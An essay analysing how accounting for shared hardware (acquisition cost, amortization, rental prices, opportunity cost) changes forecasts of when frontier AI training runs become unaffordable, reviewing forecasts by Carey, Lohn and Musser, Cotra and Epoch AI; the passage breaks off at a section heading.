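# Shared computing fleets and the affordable size of frontier AI training runs

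## What a training run costs when the hardware has other uses

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would soon cost more than any company or government has ever paid for one project. Between 2018 and 2022, several papers, including Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) and Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), concluded that growth in training compute would have to slow before long because single runs would cost too much. Such a prediction is called a stall forecast, and it depends on who is paying and how cost is measured.

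A developer that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips for one training run still has the chips afterward. It can train the next model on them, serve customers with them, or rent them to another company. The run costs the full billion dollars if it has to cover the chips' whole price, but it could cost a small fraction of that if these later uses cover the rest.

The cost of a training run matters for forecasts of AI progress because capability has risen along with compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the two as growing in proportion. In their model, a compute slowdown based on OpenAI's own spending projections delays the arrival of AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own research without more compute, so the date when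 spending limits slow compute growth matters less to a forecaster who expects that it can.

### What the chips do

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, by running large quantities of data through it. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, or in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second. Lohn and Musser estimate that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

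Developers train AI models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the mathematics of machine learning, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A cluster is a large group of these chips, linked by a fast network so that they can work on one model together. A company's fleet is all the AI chips it owns or rents, whatever it uses them for. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure fleets in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

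The final training run, the computation that produces a released model, is only one of a fleet's jobs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that precedes it: experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model writes), tests of which ideas work, and models that the company never releases. This work and the final run together make up research compute. Inference comes afterwards and means running the trained model to answer requests from customers or from inside the company.

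A large fleet can run many jobs at once, sometimes for more than one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs simultaneously, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that the company is training its model Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic, a competitor.

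### Three costs for the same run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost of past runs in several ways, and three of its measures recur throughout the debate.

Acquisition cost is the full price of the hardware used to train the model. Cottier and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by a price per chip that includes a share of the servers and networking equipment. Amortized cost is the part of the acquisition cost that corresponds to the share of the hardware's life the run uses. The rental price is what a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its own data centers, charges per chip-hour (one chip working for one hour). It covers the provider's profit and its costs, including buildings, cooling and maintenance staff. Multiplying the rental price by the run's total chip-hours gives what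 a customer would pay for the run.

These costs often fall on different companies. Epoch AI's survey of chip users notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with huge fleets of their own. When OpenAI trains a model on a cloud provider's machines, it pays rent and the provider pays the acquisition cost, so OpenAI may be able to afford the run only because a larger company has already financed the cluster.

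Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and acquisition cost for estimating the capital a newcomer must raise and the financial risk it takes on. A stall forecast involves both questions, so choosing between the two measures is hard.

### The formula behind a stall forecast

Every stall forecast rests on a simple product:

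affordable run size = spending ceiling × compute per dollar

The spending ceiling is the most that the forecaster assumes anyone would spend on one run, and the affordable run size is the compute that this amount buys. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses the same calculation, with spending expressed as a fraction of GDP. To estimate when the cost of the largest run would reach the ceiling, Carey needed that cost at the time and the rate at which it was growing. The comparison has to be in dollars because hardware progress keeps making a given number of FLOP cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that dollar cost is a better guide than FLOP to what an actor is willing to spend.

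Compute per dollar depends on how fast a chip works and what an hour of it costs. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that, turned upside down, gives:

compute per dollar = (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) ÷ price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For the main phase of training on Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilization between 15% and 35%, and a price between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. A spending limit of $1 billion therefore allows a run of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 5 million petaFLOPS-days, which is about 1,400 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Halving the hourly price would double the size of the affordable run.

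The price of a chip-hour can depend on how the hardware's cost is accounted for. If the run must pay for the whole cluster, each hour is very expensive because the chip's full cost is divided among only the hours of that run. An hour is cheap if the run pays only for its share, since the cost is then spread over every hour the chip will work.

A forecaster can also account for the hardware's other uses by raising the ceiling on spending. The run is still priced at the cost of acquiring the hardware, so compute per dollar stays low. But the forecaster assumes that a company will spend far more on a cluster than on a run, because the cluster will have other valuable uses afterwards. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's look back at an influential 2020 forecast, treats the division of the fleet among its uses as a separate factor. There, the growth of compute is the product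 of willingness to spend on chips and data centers, the price of compute, and the time for which companies keep their chips on a frontier run instead of on smaller models, experiments or consumer services.

### A billion-dollar cluster

An invented example shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a cluster costs $1 billion and works for four years, or 1,460 days, and that a developer uses all of it for a final training run of 100 days. (The length is realistic: Epoch AI put the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at between 90 and 165 days.)

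If the whole cluster is charged to the run, the run costs $1 billion. If the run is charged a straight-line share for using 100 days of the cluster's 1,460-day life, it costs about $68 million. Electricity would add about $7 million, based on Cottier and colleagues' sample, in which it averaged 9% of hardware and energy cost together. If the developer rents the cluster at twice the straight-line cost, it pays about $137 million. Cottier and colleagues found a ratio close to two when they compared rental bills with amortized costs, though public cloud prices overstate what a developer pays if it owns its chips or has a private agreement with a provider.

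Straight-line amortization is the simplest method, but chips lose more value when they are new. Cottier and colleagues charge a run for the value the hardware loses during it, and assume that hardware keeps about 72% of its value each year. The 100-day run costs about $88 million on a new cluster and $64 million on a year-old one by their formula.

| What the run pays for | Cost of the 100-day run | Size of run that $1 billion covers |
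|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster | $1 billion | 1× |
| Rent at twice the straight-line cost | $137 million | 7× |
| Loss of value on a new cluster, by the method of Cottier and colleagues | $88 million | 11× |
| Straight-line share of four years | $68 million | 15× |

The last column follows from the formula. When a run accounts for only 100/1,460 of the cluster's price, a developer with $1 billion to spend on the run can use a $14.6 billion cluster. That cluster has about 15 times as many chips as a $1 billion cluster, so it does about 15 times as much arithmetic in 100 days. Its hardware costs $10 million per day over its life, so $1 billion of the cost is for the run and the other $13.6 billion is for whatever the cluster does in the remaining 1,360 days.

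The size of run that a budget covers depends on how much of the cluster's remaining time other users pay for. If they use only half of it and the cluster is idle for the rest, the cost is spread over 780 paid days, and $1 billion covers a run 7.8 times as large as the original. If nobody wants the cluster after the run, the multiple falls to one and the run must bear the full acquisition cost. The multiple is the number of paid days, including those of the run, divided by the length of the run in days. Other demand for AI chips does exist, and Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. But this does not show that customers would pay enough for a particular cluster to cover its cost.

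Someone must also raise the $14.6 billion before the run begins, so amortization lowers the cost of the run but not the capital the builder needs. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI associates investments of up to $1 billion with buying GPUs, which takes about half a year, and investments of $10 billion to $30 billion with building a very large data center or power plant, which takes two to three years. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their study, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) name investment as a key potential bottleneck, because developers will struggle to raise the capital for hardware unless investors expect a return. Renting shifts the problem of raising capital to the provider, at least when the tenant can leave after 100 days. A developer that has to book capacity for years is in much the same position as an owner and must find its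 own uses for the time left after the run.

A forecaster can account for the hardware's other uses by lowering the price charged to the run or by raising the spending ceiling, but doing both for the same reason counts the other users' money twice. If a forecaster charges the run only its straight-line share of the cluster's cost and also raises the ceiling from $1 billion to $14.6 billion because other users will pay for most of the cluster, the affordable run comes out about 213 times as large instead of about 15 times. The opposite mistake is to set the ceiling at what a company would be willing to use up on one run and then compare it with the full price of a cluster that will outlast the run by years.

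### Cost sharing and revenue funding

People sometimes explain large training runs by "hidden funding" from a company's other business. The phrase can mean two different things.

Cost sharing means splitting the cost of hardware among its uses. In the example, the training run uses the cluster for 100 days and costs only $68 million, because customers send requests to the cluster for the next 1,360 days and their payments cover those days. In the formula, cost sharing raises compute per dollar.

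Revenue funding means that income from products or rented capacity pays for a run, whichever hardware earned that income. It raises the amount a company can spend but doesn't change how much compute each dollar buys. Suppose a company with a profitable search engine buys the $1 billion cluster, trains one model on it and then switches it off for good. Advertising revenue pays for the run, but the run still costs $1 billion because the cluster has no other use to share the cost.

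The same machines can train models and serve customers. When a customer pays to use a model, part of the payment covers the chip-hours that served the request, and only what remains after the company's other expenses can pay for training. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. Revenue had covered about half of the computing bill and now exceeded it, although the company still made an operating loss of $693 million. These totals combine training and inference, so they don't show that any particular run became cheaper.

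We can tell whether other customers share the cost of a cluster or only fund the training run by asking what would happen if they left. If they had been sharing the cost, the run would have to cover the days they would have paid for, and its cost would rise from $68 million towards $1 billion. If they had only been funding the run, its cost would stay the same, but the company would need another source of cash, such as its investors.

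## How the stall forecasts priced a training run

The best-known stall forecasts extend a trend that OpenAI measured in May 2018. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated the computation used to produce prominent AI results, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which surpassed human players in 2017. The largest runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

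OpenAI also believed that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, though the amortized cost was much lower. Most neural-network compute went to inference, so companies could switch those chips to training or afford to buy far larger fleets. Because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, OpenAI thought that absolute limits were far away and that the trend could continue for several more years. The argument from shared hardware therefore predates the stall forecasts, which took their growth rate from the same document.

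### Carey and a share of DeepMind's hardware

Carey replied two months later that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years at most. His calculation starts with AlphaGo Zero, which he priced at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.

Carey reached that figure in two ways. A press report quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the system trained on hardware worth up to $35 million, and added that other DeepMind projects used the same machines. Carey subtracted part of that sum for the other projects, added something for electricity, and got $10 million to $30 million. He also made an estimate from Google's public price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU. At that price the final run alone would have cost $35 million, but Carey judged that cloud compute was probably ten times as expensive as Google's own. This brought the final run down to about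 $3 million and the whole project to between $3 million and $10 million. The two ranges meet at $10 million, but both depend on rough guesses, since Carey had no record of how much the other projects used the hardware or of what Google paid internally.

Carey assumed that compute for the largest experiment doubled every 3.5 months, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the experiment's cost rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He made a small error by using 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold steps in a year. With the correct rate, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and his dates move three to six months earlier, which makes little difference to his argument.

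Carey set one ceiling for governments and another for companies. Because the United States had spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, he supposed that it might spend the same share, $200 billion, on one AI experiment. The trend would reach that sum in five to six years, between mid-2023 and mid-2024. For companies he chose $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion), which the trend would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years, between early 2022 and early 2023. At the early end of that range, the largest run would be about 7,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero, or 13 million petaFLOPS-days. His outer limit of ten years applies only if new hardware makes computation a further thousand times cheaper.

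*On AI and Compute*, a follow-up post from March 2019, dealt with shared hardware more explicitly. It estimated that a project 100 times the size of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, would cost about $700 million in late 2019 if companies spread hardware costs over several projects, and $2 billion to $3 billion if they did not. The post used the lower figure as its main estimate and projected that the trend could continue for about two and a half more years, until around autumn 2021, before even companies the size of Google and Amazon could no longer afford it.

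### Lohn and Musser and the price of the cloud

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published their forecast in January 2022. They priced runs at what a cloud customer pays, reasoning that a provider shares its overheads among many projects and recovers them in its prices. They conceded that a developer might save some money by buying chips directly. But they thought cloud providers worked on fairly narrow margins, and pointed out that most major AI projects had rented their hardware.

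The claim about margins is doubtful. Carey had put Google's internal cost at a tenth of its cloud price. Epoch AI reported in its 2023 study of dollar training costs that Google Cloud discounted its newest TPU by 37% for customers who committed to one year and by 55% for three years. Google presumably still made a profit at the three-year price.

Lohn and Musser calculated that one of Google's third-generation TPUs, running at its advertised peak, needed about 57 hours to perform a petaFLOPS-day, at a cost of about $450, or nearly $8 an hour. At this rate, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. They acknowledged that $4.6 million was probably closer, because chips in real training runs reach at most 30% to 50% of their peak speed. They assumed full speed so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating the cost. This assumption understates the price of a run by a factor of two or three, which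 would roughly cancel a twofold markup in the cloud price.

Lohn and Musser then applied the price to the trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 should have taken just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. The projected cost passes that of the National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022 and that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023. It passes the cost of a year of the Apollo program, which they put at $450 billion in today's terms, in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the projected cost passes GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it doubles every two years, in May 2027.

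The Apollo figure looks too high. Lohn and Musser put the program's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, but Carey cites a peak budget of $4.5 billion for all of NASA in 1966, which was about 0.55% of that year's $815 billion GDP. A ceiling a quarter as high would bring the Apollo date forward by about seven months.

Lohn and Musser used these sums, which rose as high as US GDP for a single run, to show that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest. They suspected that it already had. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) had made the same point the year before. It counted less than one doubling in the size of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the previous three years. By 2021, a run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Epoch AI's study gave a 70%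 probability that the most expensive run of 2021 cost less than $45 million, a tenth of what Lohn and Musser's line implied. Cottier and colleagues later found that the amortized cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Lohn and Musser also estimated costs without relying on the trend. They used an equation that relates a language model's size to the least compute needed to train it well. Training a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within a government's means.

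Besides cost, they cited two reasons to expect a slowdown: the difficulty of coordinating many processors on a single model, which they called arguably the main obstacle, and the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centers each year, probably an overestimate, and that an accelerator lasts three years. By December 2025, a single run on the trend line would need every accelerator in every data center for three years. If the supply estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would still be no later than December 2026.

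Different accounting cannot make that run affordable. The run occupies the chips for their whole working lives, leaving no time for other users to pay for, so it must bear the chips' entire cost.

### Forecasts that spread the hardware's price over two years

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the forecast that Astral Codex Ten revisited, estimates when developers will be able to afford enough compute for transformative AI, partly by projecting spending on the largest training run. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's best guess was that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years. From around 2035, spending growth would slow towards the growth rate of the economy, and spending would be capped at 1% of the richest country's GDP. Cotra forecast a gradual slowdown over decades, whereas Carey, like Lohn and Musser,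 expected a fast trend to break within a few years.

Cotra assumed that a developer replaces hardware after two years. Epoch AI adopted the same figure for its own estimates, and its formula shows what the assumption does:

compute per dollar = (peak FLOP per second ÷ price of the chip) × utilization × seconds in two years

For the Nvidia V100, which Epoch AI priced at about $9,030, the charge is $0.52 an hour, compared with the $1.50 that the cloud company Lambda charged at the time. The formula assumes that the chip does useful work for the rest of the two years, so the cost is completely shared, though over a fairly short life.

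The studies differ widely even about a single run. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, while Cotra and her colleague Davidson estimated $2.8 million and Carey estimated $10 million. The calculation at public cloud prices gives $35 million. Epoch AI suspected that its figure was too low. It assumed that DeepMind's other projects had together used the $35 million of hardware about as much as AlphaGo Zero did, which would make AlphaGo Zero's share of the cost at least half, or about $17 million.

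Epoch AI used its method in its own forecast, published in January 2023. It started from Minerva, a 2022 Google language model whose final training run it estimated cost $3.27 million, and set a ceiling of $233 billion, 1% of US GDP in 2021. Costs across all the systems it studied had grown about threefold a year, and at that pace the largest run would reach the ceiling in 2032. Costs for large-scale systems alone had grown only about 1.6-fold a year, which would put the date at 2047. The study's best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. That estimate instead started from a run costing $380 million in 2025 and relied partly on intuition for the growth rate.

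This forecast counts only each run's share of the hardware cost and leaves out electricity, but it still predicts a ceiling. It differs from Lohn and Musser's forecast mainly in the growth rate of costs, which they put at about tenfold a year.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was closer to Lohn and Musser on price. Epoch AI reports that he estimated it would cost a cloud customer $9 million to $23 million to train PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Epoch AI's own method gave $3.2 million. Heim knew that the cloud estimate did not apply to Google, which used its own data center. According to Fortune (2024), he later warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. "Hardware cost" could mean either the full price of the machines or only the share of that price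 assigned to the run.

Forecasters can also avoid prices by projecting compute directly, using a single growth rate that combines the effects of cheaper hardware and higher spending. Such a projection has no cost basis to correct, but it also cannot show when a run becomes unaffordable.

### Whether any run paid for a whole cluster

Carey counted less than a third of the $35 million hardware cost toward AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser used hourly rental prices, and Cotra counted only a fraction of the hardware's two-year life. None of them assigned a single run the full cost of acquiring a cluster that would later do other work, so the complaint that they treated each run as a separate purchase misdescribes their methods.

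The objection has more force against Lohn and Musser's figures. They cite a Google Cloud price of $2.94 an hour for the Nvidia A100, the leading GPU of the time. Running 7,600 A100s for a year at that price costs about $196 million, in line with their estimate for the model 100 times the size of GPT-3. Epoch AI cites purchase prices of $10,000 to $15,000 per A100, so buying 7,600 would have cost $76 million to $114 million. Servers, networking and electricity would add to that, but the total would be of the same order as the rent, and after a year the buyer would still own chips with two of their three years left.

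In effect, the rental payments for a year-long run at the public cloud price cover the purchase price of its GPUs, even though Lohn and Musser don't include that purchase price in the run's cost. A developer that could keep the chips busy for the other two years would pay much less per run. It is a separate question how much of the savings from sharing rental prices already pass on, and the public price is the highest that a large customer would pay.

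In an endnote, Lohn and Musser doubted that discounts for long commitments would help, because a developer gains more by training on more chips at once than by letting a run last longer. This is true for a customer that wants the chips for only one run. But a company with further models to train, experiments to do and users to serve could fill a three-year booking and pay the discounted price throughout, including during the largest run. Lohn and Musser do not consider such a company in the endnote, so here their forecast does treat the run in isolation.

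Even so, how expensive compute looks in a forecast depends on more than the choice of basis. Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaFLOPS-days is about $5,400 per petaFLOPS-day. That is twelve times Lohn and Musser's price, even though he discounted for sharing and they used cloud prices. His figure includes experiments and assumes older hardware. AlphaGo Zero also played its training games on first-generation TPUs, which each rented for about 20 times as much as a GPU on Google Cloud.

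### Income and the spending ceilings

The spending ceilings are easier to criticize. Carey compared a single experiment with a company's research budget or with the Manhattan Project, and Lohn and Musser compared a single run with a fusion laboratory, the Higgs search and Apollo. Governments did not expect these public projects to pay for themselves through sales. A company that trains a model can sell access to it, and if the sales cover the cost, last year's research budget doesn't limit what it can spend.

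*On AI and Compute* bases its corporate ceiling on the assumption that companies will hold their research budgets roughly constant. More money for AI would then have to come out of other research, which companies would be reluctant to allow. According to a note to the post, the assumption could fail if companies kept raising their total budgets, as Amazon and Google were doing at the time.

Lohn and Musser knew that trained models would be used heavily in commercial products. They cite Nvidia's claim that 80% to 90% of the compute in AI applications goes to inference, and conclude that their forecast is, if anything, too generous, because serving a model adds to its cost and leaves fewer chips for training. OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact in 2018, since a company with a large inference fleet has chips to train on and a reason to buy more. Inference does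 compete with training for chips, which OpenAI's reading leaves out, but customers also pay for inference, and Lohn and Musser's forecast doesn't count those payments.

The forecasters observed that many applications can share the investment in one very large model, because adapting it to a new task takes far less compute than training it. Their example was Codex, a code-writing program OpenAI had made from GPT-3, which they described as financially viable. They took this as a sign that developers would turn from larger runs to products, and did not consider whether income from those products might pay for the larger runs.

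The forecasters had little income from AI to count. In 2021, a reader who commented on *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* asked what anyone had earned to cover GPT-3's cost of $5 million to $12 million, and said that AI would have to pay for itself before it could take off. The forecasts' spending ceilings were also generous in other respects. It is hard to imagine Google spending its whole research budget on one experiment, and Carey called his figures upper bounds. He did allow for income in extreme cases, noting that the trend might stop early if AI research proved less useful than expected, and that only enormous economic gains from AI could sustain it for much more than a decade.

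In its 2023 forecast, Epoch AI informally compared its ceiling of roughly $200 billion with the 2021 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $257.6 billion. It found it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of its revenue on one run. It put the probability of a run that large by 2035 above 10%, because better AI would earn more, but below 50%. It also expected investment to speed up once AI demonstrably affected the economy, and recommended further study of how AI revenue affects spending.

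Most of the funding the ceilings omit would come from revenue. Carey and Cotra had already lowered the price of a run because the hardware had other uses, so raising their ceilings for the same reason would count that money twice. Only income from the trained model, or profit on the other uses beyond their share of the cost, could justify a higher ceiling. Lohn and Musser's tenant receives nothing from the hardware's other users, who pay the cloud provider, so the funding missing from its ceiling is also the income from the model.

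A higher ceiling or a lower price delays the stall less when projected growth is faster. Raising the ceiling tenfold or cutting the price to a tenth would delay Lohn and Musser's dates by about 11 months and Carey's by 1.1 to 1.4 years. In Cotra's projection, the same change would add more than six years while spending doubles every two years, before the economy's own growth sets the pace. The treatment of shared hardware therefore matters least in the forecasts that predicted the earliest stalls.

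| Forecast | What the run pays for | Spending ceiling | Assumed growth | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey (2018), companies | A share of the hardware, at internal cost | $20 billion | Cost rises tenfold every 1.1–1.4 years | Early 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey (2018), US government | A share of the hardware, at internal cost | $200 billion | Cost rises tenfold every 1.1–1.4 years | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
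| *On AI and Compute* (2019) | Hardware cost spread over several projects | Research budget of a company like Google, over $20 billion | Compute rises about tenfold a year; its price halves every four years | About autumn 2021 |
| Cotra (2020), as described by Epoch AI | A share of the hardware's price over two years | 1% of the richest country's GDP | Spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 | Growth slows from about 2035 |
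| Lohn and Musser (2022) | Cloud price, $450 per petaFLOPS-day | Cost of large public projects; US GDP as the extreme case | Compute doubles every 3.4 months at constant prices | Break by about 2024; GDP passed in June 2026 |
| Epoch AI (2023), simple extrapolation | A share of the hardware's price over two years | $233 billion | Cost rises about threefold a year | 2032 |
| Epoch AI (2023), best guess | A share of the hardware's price over two years | $233 billion | Cost rises about 1.6-fold a year from $380 million in 2025 | 2040 |

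## When sharing hardware makes a run cheaper in theory

The price of a cluster that trains a model and then serves customers is a joint cost, meaning that no part of it belongs to training alone or to serving alone. Similarly, an airline that carries passengers and freight on the same plane pays for only one crew and one load of fuel. An accountant can split the cluster's price between the two uses according to the hours each takes or the income each brings in, but neither split is uniquely correct.

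A training run's share of the cost should at least cover what the company would save by not doing the run. Otherwise, the other users are subsidizing it. If the share is more than the cost of a cluster bought for the run alone, the developer would do better to buy one. For the hypothetical $1 billion cluster, the lower limit can be less than a hundredth of the upper limit.

### What the chips would otherwise have done

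A developer that buys a cluster in order to train a model can work out the cost of the run like this:

cost of run = purchase price − value of the hardware's remaining use + running costs

If the developer already owns the cluster, the purchase price is a sunk cost. The first term then becomes what the hardware would be worth without the run, and most of the run's cost is opportunity cost, the income the developer gives up by training on the chips.

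The example's prices come from *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how cloud companies bill for AI models' hidden reasoning. The study assumes that an eight-GPU server costs $285,000, plus 18% for networking and storage. At that price, $1 billion buys about 23,800 GPUs, and a 100-day run on all of them uses 57 million chip-hours.

Suppose these chips would otherwise stand idle. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kilowatts on average during training. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the run costs about $8 million, plus cooling. The extra cost is slightly lower because idle chips also draw some power.

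A developer can't plan on paying so little. A cluster that sits idle for 100 days is a sign that someone bought too much hardware or had a gap between jobs, and a developer that buys extra chips to keep idle for its next run must count their price as part of that run's cost. At $8 million for each $1 billion of hardware, a $1 billion budget would power a run 125 times as large, but no developer is likely to have $125 billion worth of idle chips.

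If customers would have rented the chips, the owner gives up that rent by using them for the training run. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that specialist cloud companies listed H100s at about $2 to $3.50 an hour in September 2026. At those prices, the run costs $114 million to $200 million in lost rent. Electricity adds nothing to that cost, since the owner would have paid for it either way. Lost income can outweigh energy costs, as Newkirk and colleagues found when they compared ways of powering data centers. Solar power with batteries on a direct-current network was rarely the cheapest source of energy, but it was quick to build. Once they counted the computing that a data center loses while it waits for power, it became the cheapest of their options in 85% of US locations.

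Finally, if nobody wants the chips after the run, perhaps because newer ones have made them obsolete, the cost of the run includes the chips' full price.

| What the chips would do without the run | Cost of the 100-day run |
|---|---|
| Stand idle | About $8 million |
| Earn $2 to $3.50 an hour from customers | $114 million to $200 million |
| Nothing, because the developer buys them for this run and they have no later use | About $1.01 billion |

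The straight-line share of $68 million falls between the idle and rented cases, but it leaves out the cost of tying up money in hardware. *Measuring Capital* (2009), an OECD manual for national statisticians, calls it a misconception that depreciation is the full cost of using an asset. An owner's rental price also includes a return on capital, and sometimes an item for changes in the asset's market price, according to a paper from the UN Statistics Division. Adding a return of 9.33% a year, the rate in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, raises the run's share of the hardware's cost over a four-year life from $68 million to about $85 million.

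### Whether rental prices already include sharing

A cloud provider buys a chip once and rents it to one customer after another. If providers compete, the rent should fall until it just covers the chip's price, the running costs and a return on capital, spread over the hours customers pay for. A customer that trains for 100 days then pays for only those 100 days. A forecast that uses such a rental price, as Lohn and Musser's did, already includes the savings from sharing. Lowering the price again because the hardware has other users would count those savings twice.

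Prices at specialist clouds fit this argument. The central scenario in *Who Pays for Thinking?* spreads a server's cost over five years and assumes that its chips are busy 70% of the time. Each hour of chip use then costs $2.40 before electricity, which is within the range that specialist clouds charge. The cost would fall to $1.90 if the chips were busy 90% of the time and rise to $3.40 if they were busy 50% of the time. A developer that kept its fleet 90% busy would therefore save about a fifth compared with a typical provider at 70%. These costs are based on assumptions, not a provider's accounts.

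*From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the average list price of an H100 at the three major cloud providers at $8 an hour, over three times the scenario's cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs costs about $3 million, and that renting one for a year at list prices costs much more than buying it and running it for a year. Some of the rent covers hours when nobody uses the machines, but a forecast based on these list prices would still include a good deal of profit in the run's cost, as well as the run's share of the hardware.

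A developer also can't assume that it could rent tens of thousands of connected chips for the same hourly price per chip as renting one. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that most computing capacity is under contract well before it exists, because a builder needs a customer's commitment to borrow the money. That customer usually can't end the contract after a 100-day run.

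SpaceX is an exception because it built capacity before it had customers. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast and no relation to Dylan, wrote in 2026 that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about twice the spot price, the rate for capacity rented without a long commitment. In the interview he put the price of this capacity at $40 billion per gigawatt, presumably for a year, which would make the block about 270 megawatts. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months for the main phase of training its Mythos model. If the GPUs that Google rents are on one network, a developer could rent enough for one of the largest runs, but the premium could cancel much of the saving from sharing.

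### More chips for less time

A developer with no other use for its hardware can still get cheap computation by training slowly. A $68 million cluster running for four years does as much arithmetic as a $1 billion cluster does in 100 days, and the developer doesn't pay for hardware that sits unused after the run. But the model's design would be four years out of date by the time training finished.

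Sharing solves this problem because a training run needs many chips for a few months, and other work can use them for the rest of their service life. The developer gets its model in 100 days at about the same cost per operation as the four-year run.

Sharing hardware makes a run cheaper only if the other users need the same equipment. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, networking and storage make up about 15% of the capital cost, or $153 million of a $1 billion cluster. If later users did not need them, the run would have to pay the full $153 million, more than twice the run's straight-line share of the whole cluster's cost.

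Sharing also exposes the developer to a fall in demand. If the other users of the $14.6 billion cluster pay 10% less than the expected $13.6 billion, the developer loses $1.36 billion, more than the run's budget. A fall in demand for AI would reduce rents, the resale value of chips and the developer's income from its own products, and would probably make investors more cautious at the same time. A long lease to another company passes some of the risk to the tenant, as long as the tenant can keep paying.

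Companies have to reserve data centers one to two years before they use them, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example of the danger (Fortune, 2026). He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion worth of computing because it expected $1 trillion in revenue, and then earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

When customer demand for chips falls, so does the opportunity cost of using them for a training run. The developer could then train a very large model for little more than the price of electricity, but it would still owe the money for the cluster. A low opportunity cost is therefore poor evidence that a company can afford a run.

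### How much of the fleet inference can fill

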